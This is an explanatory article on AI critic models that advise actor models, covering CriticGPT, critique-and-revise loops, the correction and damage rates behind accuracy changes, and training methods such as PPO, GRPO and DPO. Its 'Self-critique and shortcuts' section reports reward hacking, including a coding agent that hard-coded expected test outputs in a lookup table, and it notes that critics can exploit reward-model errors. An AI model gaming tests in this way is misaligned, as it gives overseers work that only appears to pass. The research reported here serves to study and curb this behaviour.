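# AI critic models that advise another model: what they improve, how they overfit, and how to keep their suggestions diverse and auditable

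## What a critic model is and how it advises another model

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's work and writes criticism or advice about it. The other model, called the actor, can use the advice before it gives its final answer or takes its next step. Some papers call the critic an advisor and the actor a generator, an executor or a student. Developers use critics to find bugs in code, to improve essays and research reports, to steer agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), and to produce examples that the actor can later learn from.

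In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT has to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. Its function converts the path to an absolute one and uses `startswith()` to check that it begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to write critiques, commented that a user could bypass this check with a symbolic link or a similarly named directory. It recommended Python's `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust.

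Both objections are right. `startswith()` compares characters, and `/safedir-old/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir`. People make this mistake too. OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project, used the same prefix test in its own security guidance, in sample code meant to show programmers the correct method. In the bug report *Docs*, Kaiser ran that code from `/home/ad`, and it approved a file in `/home/admin`. Even a correct criticism can take some work to confirm. The first person who tried to reproduce the bug got the opposite result, and Kaiser pointed out that the outcome depends on the directory in which the script runs.

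OpenAI's example stops at the critique, because the intended reader was a human trainer. An actor that received the same critique might revise the check like this (the code is an illustration):

```python
safe_dir = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
target = os.path.realpath(path)
if os.path.commonpath([target, safe_dir]) != safe_dir:
    raise PermissionError("path is outside /safedir")
```

CriticGPT proposed `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. That deals with `/safedir-old`, but not with a symbolic link inside `/safedir` that points somewhere else. For that the code needs `realpath`, which eliminates symbolic links from a path, according to the Python documentation's *os.path* page. The corrected sample in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* uses both functions. CriticGPT's critique therefore contained several suggestions, where a suggestion is one separable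 claim or proposed change. It identified two weaknesses but named one function, which fixes only one of them. An actor that added only the recommended call would have followed the advice and still left the code vulnerable to symbolic links.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, write the exchange with four symbols. The task is $x$, the actor's first answer is $y_0$, the critique is $c$ and the revised answer is $y_1$. With $\pi$ for the actor and $\kappa$ for the critic, one round looks like this:

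$$y_0 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x, y_0), \qquad y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_0, c)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "sampled from", since a language model draws its text from a probability distribution and may write a different critique of the same answer next time. The model sees whatever is to the right of the bar. In Kim and colleagues' prompts for creative writing, the critic gets the task and the first answer, and is told to give concise, specific feedback on the most important issues and not to rewrite anything. The actor gets the task, its earlier answer and the critique, and is told to return the full revision without explaining the changes. Anyone who wants to know which suggestions the actor took therefore has to compare $y_0$ with $y_1$.

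Some critics see more than this. The one in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) receives the official score for the actor's attempt and must base its one or two suggestions strictly on that score. By contrast, *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) has a model review a customer-service agent step by step, and one version of the prompt hides the reference answer, the scoring criteria, the user's hidden scenario and the state of the database, so the reviewer has exactly the information the agent has. The difference matters when interpreting results, because a critic that has seen the score knows something the actor could not have known, and in ordinary use there is often no score to show it.

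A better $y_1$ does not prove that the critique helped, either, since the actor might have improved just by trying again. Kim and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter actor whose first answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a test of generated writing. Asking the actor to revise without a critique raised the average by 0.97 points, and giving every answer the same critique, which asked for more clarity and relevance, raised it by 1.01. Critiques from a critic the researchers had trained raised it by 2.78 when matched to the right answers, but by only 0.55 when shuffled so that each answer got a critique meant for a different one. In this setup, roughly a third of the apparent benefit of criticism would have come from revising anyway.

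### Scores, tests and value functions

Several other components evaluate a model's output, and the literature sometimes uses their names interchangeably. A judge model scores an answer or picks the better of two. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes judges as mostly evaluating qualities such as helpfulness or creativity, where there is no correct answer to compare against. A reward model learns to predict human ratings, and its predictions serve as the scores that another model tries to raise during training. Neither advises the actor. For example, a judge might give the `/safedir` function six out of ten without identifying which line to change.

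A verifier checks correctness and returns pass or fail. For mathematics, it can be an answer key. For code, it can be a unit test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A unit test that requested `/safedir-old/keys.txt` would catch the error in ChatGPT's function more reliably than any critic. But somebody has to think of that test first, and nobody can write one for a short story or a research report. Kim and colleagues want critiques to cover the cases where no such test is available.

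The distinction between reward models and critics has blurred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) surveys "generative" reward models, which write out criticism and reasoning before giving a verdict. Such a model serves as a critic if the developer passes that text to the actor, but only as a judge if the developer keeps just the verdict.

The oldest use of the word "critic" comes from classical reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. An actor-critic method pairs a policy that chooses actions with a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The estimate is a value function. In its state-action form, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, usually with later rewards counting for less. The critic gives only this number, with no explanation in words.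 *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits language models badly, because a single number combines many kinds of failure and gives little hint of how to improve.

The replacement for the value function still evaluates actions, but it produces text instead of a number. It first generates several short summaries of how the task might unfold after a given action. From these summaries, it writes an assessment that explains why the action is good or bad, and the actor uses this assessment to refine the action. This makes it a critic in the sense used here. The same underlying model plays every role, with a different prompt for each.

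### Ways to arrange the advice

In self-critique, one model plays both roles, and the best-known early systems worked this way. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it without further training. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent writes down what went wrong in one attempt and keeps the note in memory for the next.

A second model costs more to run, but a developer can train it even when they can't train the actor, as when they rent a frontier model through an interface and cannot change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains small open models to advise larger closed ones. The critic can be much weaker than the actor overall, as long as it has learned something about the task that the actor lacks. If it hasn't, the actor gains little from the advice. On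 MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the paper's trained advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance.

Advice can also come before there is anything to criticize. In the basic setup of Asawa and colleagues, the advisor reads only the task and the actor reads the advice before answering, so there is no first attempt $y_0$. Their three-step version restores it. They found that this version worked better on a hard tax-calculation test, and they attribute this to checking an attempt being easier than giving guidance without one. However, it doubles the number of calls to the actor and assumes that the first attempt can be discarded, which is true of a draft function but not of an email already sent. Hong and colleagues raise this objection to self-correction methods in general, which rely on undoing earlier actions, and they test their own agents with one chance at each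 task.

On long tasks, designers must also decide how often the critic gives advice. When Asawa and colleagues had an advisor help a coding agent, it gave advice at the start and then after every five of the agent's actions. Longer intervals save money but weaken the advice's effect. Alternatively, the actor can decide when to call the critic as a tool, but frontier models rarely did so in Asawa and colleagues' trials.

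Whether to train the critic or simply prompt it is probably the most consequential choice. On the tax test, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of answers right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with the same advisor after training. The test set held only 25 problems, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but bad advice clearly can be worse than none. Training also changes the advice itself. For a bug in a Python library, the untrained coding advisor produced a four-part plan that would suit almost any bug (locate the code, inspect it, modify it, test the fix). After training, it told the agent to search the codebase for one particular word and gave the command.

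The reader of a critique may also be a person. OpenAI built CriticGPT for the human trainers who rate ChatGPT's answers, reasoning that as those answers improve, their remaining mistakes get harder to spot. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the format of a critique, which usually quotes several passages of the answer and attaches a comment to each. Reviewers who started from such a critique often deleted some of its comments, but an actor receives every comment unless someone adds a filtering step.

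### How critics and actors learn

Most research on critics concerns training and draws on a few standard methods. The most direct is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want and adjust the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. For a critic, the desired outputs are good critiques, which a person or a stronger model must first write. NiuTrans' *Alignment*, a textbook chapter, contrasts supervised fine-tuning with learning from human feedback and notes that developers commonly use both.

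Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers, as long as there is a way to score its responses. In the cycle Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward model or some other scorer rates them. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The difference between a response's score and the expected score is its advantage, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for CriticGPT, learns a value function to help estimate the advantage. This value function is a critic in the classical sense, and it is usually another large model that has to be stored and updated.

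Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without it. The policy writes several responses to the same input, and each one's advantage comes from comparison with the rest of the group. When Kim and colleagues train a critic this way, it writes four critiques of one first answer, the actor revises that answer once under each, and a judge scores the results. If $r_i$ is the score of critique $i$, its advantage is

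$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_4)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_4)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the scores are 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the first critique gets an advantage of 1.41, the middle two get zero and the last gets −1.41. Training makes the first more probable and the last less. Because task, first answer and actor are the same throughout the group, an easy task does not make a mediocre critique look good. If all four score alike, the critic learns nothing from that example. The method is also hungry. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 200 training examples, passed through 20 times with eight samples each, require 32,000 calls to the actor, which is why they train with cheap actors and bring in the expensive ones afterwards.

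Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. It needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning optimizer, as Manning's *Direct-alignment algorithms* explains, and is much simpler to run. A critique loop produces such pairs as a by-product: whenever the revision beats the first answer, $y_1$ is the preferred response and $y_0$ the rejected one. For each pair, training minimizes

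$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the actor from before the update, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the actor close to the frozen copy. The bracket grows as the actor raises the probability of the revision relative to the first answer, compared with the frozen copy. The formula doesn't include the critique, so the actor learns to write something closer to $y_1$ when it sees only $x$, and can then answer without a critic.

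## When a round of critique raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A critique can lead the actor to fix a wrong answer or to abandon a right one. Whether critique raises accuracy on average depends on how often each happens and on how many first answers were right.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with two rates, for tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. The correction rate, $u$, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after critique. The damage rate, $d$, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. It depends partly on how often the critic objects to good work and partly on how readily the actor gives in. If the actor alone gets a share $p_0$ of problems right, its accuracy after one round is

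$$p_1 = p_0(1-d) + (1-p_0)u$$

The first term covers right answers that survive the round, and the second covers wrong answers that the actor fixes. Subtracting $p_0$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

$$p_1 - p_0 = (1-p_0)u - p_0 d$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $p_0$ gives the break-even point:

$$p^* = \frac{u}{u+d}$$

A round of critique raises an actor's accuracy if the actor starts below the break-even point $p^*$ and lowers it if the actor starts above. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, a strong critic corrects 30% of wrong answers ($u = 0.3$) and spoils 10% of right ones ($d = 0.1$), so its break-even point is 0.75. An actor that solves 10% of problems rises to 36%, because $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$. An actor that solves 90% would fall to 84%, because out of every hundred problems it would lose nine right answers and correct only three of its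 ten wrong ones. Their weak critic has $u = 0.15$ and $d = 0.3$, so its break-even point is one third. It would still raise the first actor to 20.5%, but it would lower the second to 64.5%. The simulation starts at 10%, below both break-even points, so both critics look useful in it.

Real models can behave the same way. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models reconsider their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The small model damaged 19% of its right answers and the large one only 5%, so the large one looks like the better reviser. Yet the small model gained 25.5 percentage points and the large one lost 1.1. The small model had started at 17%, far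 below its break-even point of 65%, while the large one had started at 89%, just above its break-even point of 87%. (A start of 17% is very low for this kind of arithmetic, so some of the gain may come from a second chance to reason or to format the answer properly.)

The more accurate the actor already is, the higher the correction rate must be relative to the damage rate. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the correction rate must be three times the damage rate to break even at 75% accuracy, and 19 times at 95%. An actor at 95% therefore loses accuracy if critique damages more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixes every mistake. This means a critic that helped one actor can lower the accuracy of a more accurate successor, even if its correction and damage rates stay the same.

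A model's correction and damage rates also vary from one setting to another. Reitich gave two models each other's worked solutions to the same 500 arithmetic problems and had them solve the problems again. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after seeing Mistral's solutions, and Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after seeing Llama's. The starting accuracy at which corrections and damage would cancel out was 59% for Llama and 93% for Mistral. The models exchanged solutions rather than critiques, but the same arithmetic applies, and it suggests that a developer has to measure both rates for each pairing and each kind of task.

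### Repeated rounds

If the rates stay the same from one round to the next, accuracy follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1-u-d)\,p_t + u$$

The break-even point is the value that this formula leaves unchanged. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$p_t - p^* = (1-u-d)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

Unless both rates are 0 or both are 1, the distance to $p^*$ shrinks with every round. With the strong critic, each round leaves 60% of the remaining distance. The actor that starts at 10% rises to 36%, 52% and then 61%. The one that starts at 90% falls to 84%, 80% and then 78%. Both approach 75%, so the break-even point is also the limit of repeated critique, whatever the actor's starting accuracy. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same recurrence and treats the limit as an extrapolation, since it holds only while the rates stay constant.

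Xie and colleagues' measurements let us check that assumption. They had Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, criticize and revise its own programs without extra training, and reported how many programs went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They define these figures as shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but the numbers add up only as shares of all problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 2.30% of all problems went from wrong to right and 1.82% went from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 7.88% to 8.36%. Dividing by the size of each starting group gives a correction rate of 2.5% for the initially wrong programs (2.30/92.12) and a damage rate of 23.1% for the initially right ones (1.82/7.88). Accuracy rose only because so few programs were right to begin with.

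The rates in the table below come from the first round, and the prediction for five rounds assumes they stay constant. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Start | After one round | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even point | Five rounds, predicted | Five rounds, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 55.3 | 37.6 | 29.64 |
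| MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 76.03 |

The prediction for CodeContests is almost exact, but partly by luck. At constant rates, critique would have fixed 6.9 points' worth of solutions and broken 5.5. It actually fixed 3.8 and broke 2.4, so the two overestimates cancelled out. On MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, the first round fixed and broke equally many programs (3.49 points each). After five rounds, the fixed share had barely grown, to 3.81 points, while the broken share had reached 5.61. On LiveCodeBench, the model ended below where it started, although the first-round rates implied a gain of seven points.

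GPT-4o averaged 43.5% across three benchmarks on its own, 44.4% after one round of critiquing its own programs and 44.1% after five. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to five revisions in a row on multiple-choice mathematics questions, also found that what little improvement there was came in the first revision. A model probably finds most of the mistakes it can find in the first round, while each further round is another chance to introduce an error.

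### Knowing when to stop

Critique can damage a right answer only if that answer goes back for revision. In Xie and colleagues' setup, each critique ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the loop stops at "correct". If the verdict were always right, the damage rate would be zero, the break-even point would be 100%, and accuracy after $t$ rounds would be

$$p_t = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-u)^t$$

With $u = 0.3$, the actor that starts at 90% would then reach 93% after one round instead of falling to 84%.

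The best-known result on self-critique comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), in which GPT-4 answered 200 GSM8K problems and then reviewed its own answers. Reitich recounts that the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 after the review, but rose to 195 when the researchers used the known solutions to leave right answers alone. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers at the start, so the unaided review must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and may have changed as many as 17. With the right answers protected, the review must have fixed exactly four wrong ones.

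Outside an experiment, the correct answers are unknown, and the critic's verdict is sometimes wrong. Suppose the critic accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and only the rest are revised. The damage rate then falls from $d$ to $(1-a)d$ and the correction rate from $u$ to $(1-b)u$, as long as the verdict is independent of whether the revision would have worked. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge its own steps as it solved mathematics problems. The model accepted 89.8% of right answers but flagged only 42.6% of wrong ones.

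Even this mediocre verdict would help the weak critic from the simulation considerably. The damage rate would fall from 0.3 to 0.031 and the correction rate from 0.15 to 0.064, which moves the break-even point from one third to about 68%. However, progress on hard tasks would be slower. An actor that starts at 10% would gain 5.4 points in the first round instead of 10.5, and any wrong answer the critic accepts would never get another round.

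A developer can also use the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. Zhang trained small classifiers to make this decision from features such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when it revised only the answers the classifier selected. But on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% by always revising and stayed at 56.1% with the classifier. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was evaluated on data independent of the data used to build it.

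### Self-critique without outside information

The finding that Huang and colleagues qualified with "yet" in their title still holds on some tasks for models much newer and more capable than GPT-4. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 on MalAlgoQA, where the model has to pick which of four rationales explains a given answer to a mathematics question. When the models revised their own answers, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The researchers also had five older models answer a second time, with and without seeing their first attempt. Seeing it made no significant difference for four of the models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers slightly worse. Human annotators who got the same instructions improved from 83% to 88%.

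On MalAlgoQA, the older models revised wrong answers roughly three to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes. In a further test, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, without giving the solution. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers. For each wrong answer, three rationales were left to choose from, so random guessing would fix a third of them. Only DeepSeek-R1 (41%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37%) clearly beat that rate. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large fixed about 17%, apparently because they stuck to their first choice or switched to another plausible but wrong one.

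Tao and colleagues conclude from this that revision without outside information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer, which seems too strong. A model can have all the information it needs without having worked out the answer, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case, the satisfiability problem (SAT), in which a model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but anyone can check one by plugging in the values. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% when it reviewed its own assignments, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

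Self-critique did not improve the same Haiku model's accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Corrected answers added 12.75 points and damaged ones removed 13.25, a damage rate of 38%. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to check an answer on each BBEH task, and the gains from self-critique tended to be larger on tasks with answers that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). They did not compare self-critique with solving each problem afresh, so some of the gains may come from making a second attempt. A second attempt would hardly explain why Haiku preserved every right answer on SAT, though.

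Checkability also helps explain Zhang's mixed results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, where a model can do little more than reread the passage, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Starting accuracy probably matters too. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, already solved 92.5% of the GSM8K problems. Revision corrected 27 of its wrong answers but made 31 of its correct answers wrong. On Corr2Cause, where it had more room to improve, it gained 7.3 points.

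*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers another reason why strong models might gain little. It suggests that they make "deeper" errors, which resist self-correction, while weaker models make shallow ones that are easy to fix. In the terms used above, the correction rate would fall as the starting accuracy rises, so both reasons would limit strong models' gains. Gemini 3 Pro's perfect score on SAT doesn't fit this explanation well, since the model corrected the few problems it had missed, which were presumably the hardest. The score fits better with the idea that self-correction depends on whether the model can check the answer.

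The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models, starting from the same first answers to BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change added more errors than corrections. Tao and colleagues had models rate movie reviews and told them to revise only after identifying a specific error. This made revisions much rarer and reduced the loss of accuracy, but didn't eliminate it.

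Developers might also try hiding from the model that it is reading its own work. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Tsui found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they are presented as someone else's. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It can't fully explain why revision fails, because Tao and colleagues' prompt already described the first answer as another annotator's, and revision still didn't help.

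GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in these tests, are about a year old. Their successors may be better at critiquing their own answers, but they also start from higher accuracy and do more checking before they give a first answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate round of critique to catch.

### Critique informed by tests and tools

Outside information can raise the correction rate and lower the damage rate at the same time. Xie and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder's CodeContests programs against unit tests and had the model write a critique from the results. Accuracy rose from 7.88% to 11.76%, compared with 8.36% for self-critique alone. Relative to self-critique alone, the correction rate rose from 2.5% to 4.2% and the damage rate fell from 23.1% to zero. A critic they had trained also reached 11.76%, without seeing any test results.

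The drop in damage accounts for 1.82 points of the 3.40-point advantage over plain self-critique. That drop was easier to achieve because the prompt told the critic when a program had passed and recommended brief praise. In this respect, the tests did the same job as the known solutions in Huang and colleagues' experiment. They also helped the critic find real bugs, which is harder. The written critique seems to matter too, because giving the actor only the raw test results raised accuracy to just 8.97% and still damaged 17% of the working programs.

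A model can fail to correct its work even when the feedback is exact and complete. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. The models had up to eight revisions, and the loop stopped at the first draft that satisfied every rule, so no later round could damage a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, but Qwen3 1.7B succeeded on only 17.4%.

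Since no damage was possible, the difference must come from the first drafts and the correction rates. A model that fixed a quarter of its remaining failures each round would have about a tenth of its original failures left after eight rounds. Many models fixed far fewer, and failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word. Model size was a poor predictor of correction rates. On the word-count tasks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84.6% of the drafts that Qwen3 14B had written, while Qwen3 14B completed 15.8% of them. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged whether the feedback was to cut 10 words or add 20.

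The information also has to be right. Models can write their own unit tests, but a wrong test makes correct code look faulty. *ExeCRE* (2026) compared several ways of correcting programs with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In one method, the same model wrote and amended the tests, and the revised code was less accurate than the original. Extra material can lower accuracy even if it contains no criticism. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When it also received helper material from Mistral, it broke 100.

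### Self-critique and shortcuts

Besides making honest mistakes, models take shortcuts that raise their score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent that had to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. A critique loop that used the visible tests to decide when to stop would have found very little left to fix.

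An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, tested whether self-critique curbs reward hacking. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps improving a piece of code while seeing only a public score. At certain points, the model also had to review the code changes and scores from its earlier attempts and judge whether it was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If it thought so, later prompts included that warning. The researchers counted a run as reward hacking when the public score improved but a hidden, more realistic score did not. The table gives the percentage of such runs for 43 tasks in speeding up code for graphics chips (Kernel-Bench) and ten algorithm problems (ALE-Bench).

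| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After a significant rise in the public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Two of the four schedules helped on Kernel-Bench, but neither clearly helped on ALE-Bench, where the schedule that worked best on Kernel-Bench did the most harm. It's also hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should work when reviewing 10% or 20% does not, so the reductions on Kernel-Bench need repeating before anyone relies on them. The definition of reward hacking is broad enough to include runs where an agent honestly speeds up one operation but the full program runs no faster. A model looking for signs of cheating would have no reason to flag those runs.

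The review did not change the incentive, because the search still favored whatever had the best public score. The model could not see the hidden score, so it had no more outside information than a model rereading its own answer to a reading question. Better tests would supply some of that information, but they also had mixed effects in the main *SpecBench* experiments. Adding visible tests that combined several features shrank the gap between visible and hidden test results from 35 to 9 points for an SQL database. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that made conflicting demands on the same code.

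## Critics trained on human ratings

For tasks with no tests or answer key, developers depend on people to rate a model's answers. Raters overlook mistakes, so training on their ratings rewards answers that only look right. OpenAI built its first critics to help raters catch these mistakes. The critics pointed out possible flaws, people decided which were real, and those judgments could train better critics.

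### Early critics for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They fine-tuned models on human examples of several tasks, including writing summaries, critiquing them, and judging whether they have any flaws. People who were given eight critiques of each summary from the best model found about 50% more flaws than people working without help.

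A longer list of complaints may contain more bad ones. To check, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in their summaries. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted complaints valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra complaints were nearly as reliable.

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They compared three abilities by the quality of the summaries each one yields:

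- **Generation:** the average quality of a single summary from the model.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two summaries, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the better one.
- **Critique:** the model criticizes both summaries, a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are, and the summary with the less serious ones wins.

Models picked better summaries through discrimination than through critique, so they can apparently detect problems that they don't put into words. This gap did not shrink in larger models. For adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension, critique did better. The gap is an imperfect measure of unspoken knowledge, because a discriminator can also pick up clues that aren't flaws, such as the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor. McAleese and colleagues later trained classifiers to detect bugs that people had inserted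 into code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

These experiments predate ChatGPT and used summaries that people could check in about ten minutes. Later models show a wide gap between how well they answer questions and how well they recognize errors. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of questions correctly, but as a critic it reached the same verdict as the far stronger GPT-5.4 in 95.3% of cases. Agreement on a verdict doesn't show that the critique explains the error correctly, so that question remains open.

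### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only to imitate human examples. For CriticGPT, OpenAI added reinforcement learning and moved to a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written for real requests.

For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler.

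The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug description. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it include the inserted bug?
- Does it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
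- How good is it overall, relative to the others?

A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and OpenAI used PPO to train the critic to score well with it. (A critic can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.)

Critiques are much easier to compare when OpenAI has inserted a known bug than when the code is unmodified. Many unmodified answers contain no serious bug, and the rater may not know about the bugs that do exist. The rater then has to work out whether an obscure claim is true and notice what the critique left out, and may end up choosing whichever critique is better written. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on any other question, and their overall preferences were also more consistent when they had a reference bug. Critics trained without sabotaged code did far worse in automated tests, on both inserted and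 natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

A drawback of this method is that the bugs people insert differ from the ones ChatGPT makes. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. In training, CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### How well CriticGPT's critiques did

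On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues consider this the main reason the human critiques were preferred less often, ahead of gaps in the critics' knowledge of particular libraries. The natural bugs were ones that a person had already caught, so the results don't cover the bugs that people overlook, where a critic would be most useful.

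OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with CriticGPT's critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

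The fourfold difference probably overstates how much the written critique helps. The 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem, so some of the difference may come from choosing the right answers to recheck. Some may also come from contractors accepting false complaints. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic made up.

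In a more direct test, critiques did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a hard competitive programming problem passed its tests. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. The critic was an early version that made one attempt per solution, while OpenAI had sampled ChatGPT many times to get the solutions. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in computing effort explains the result, but they did not test whether more effort from the critic would change it.

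### The trade-off between finding bugs and inventing them

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. They compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real problems that a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are correct.

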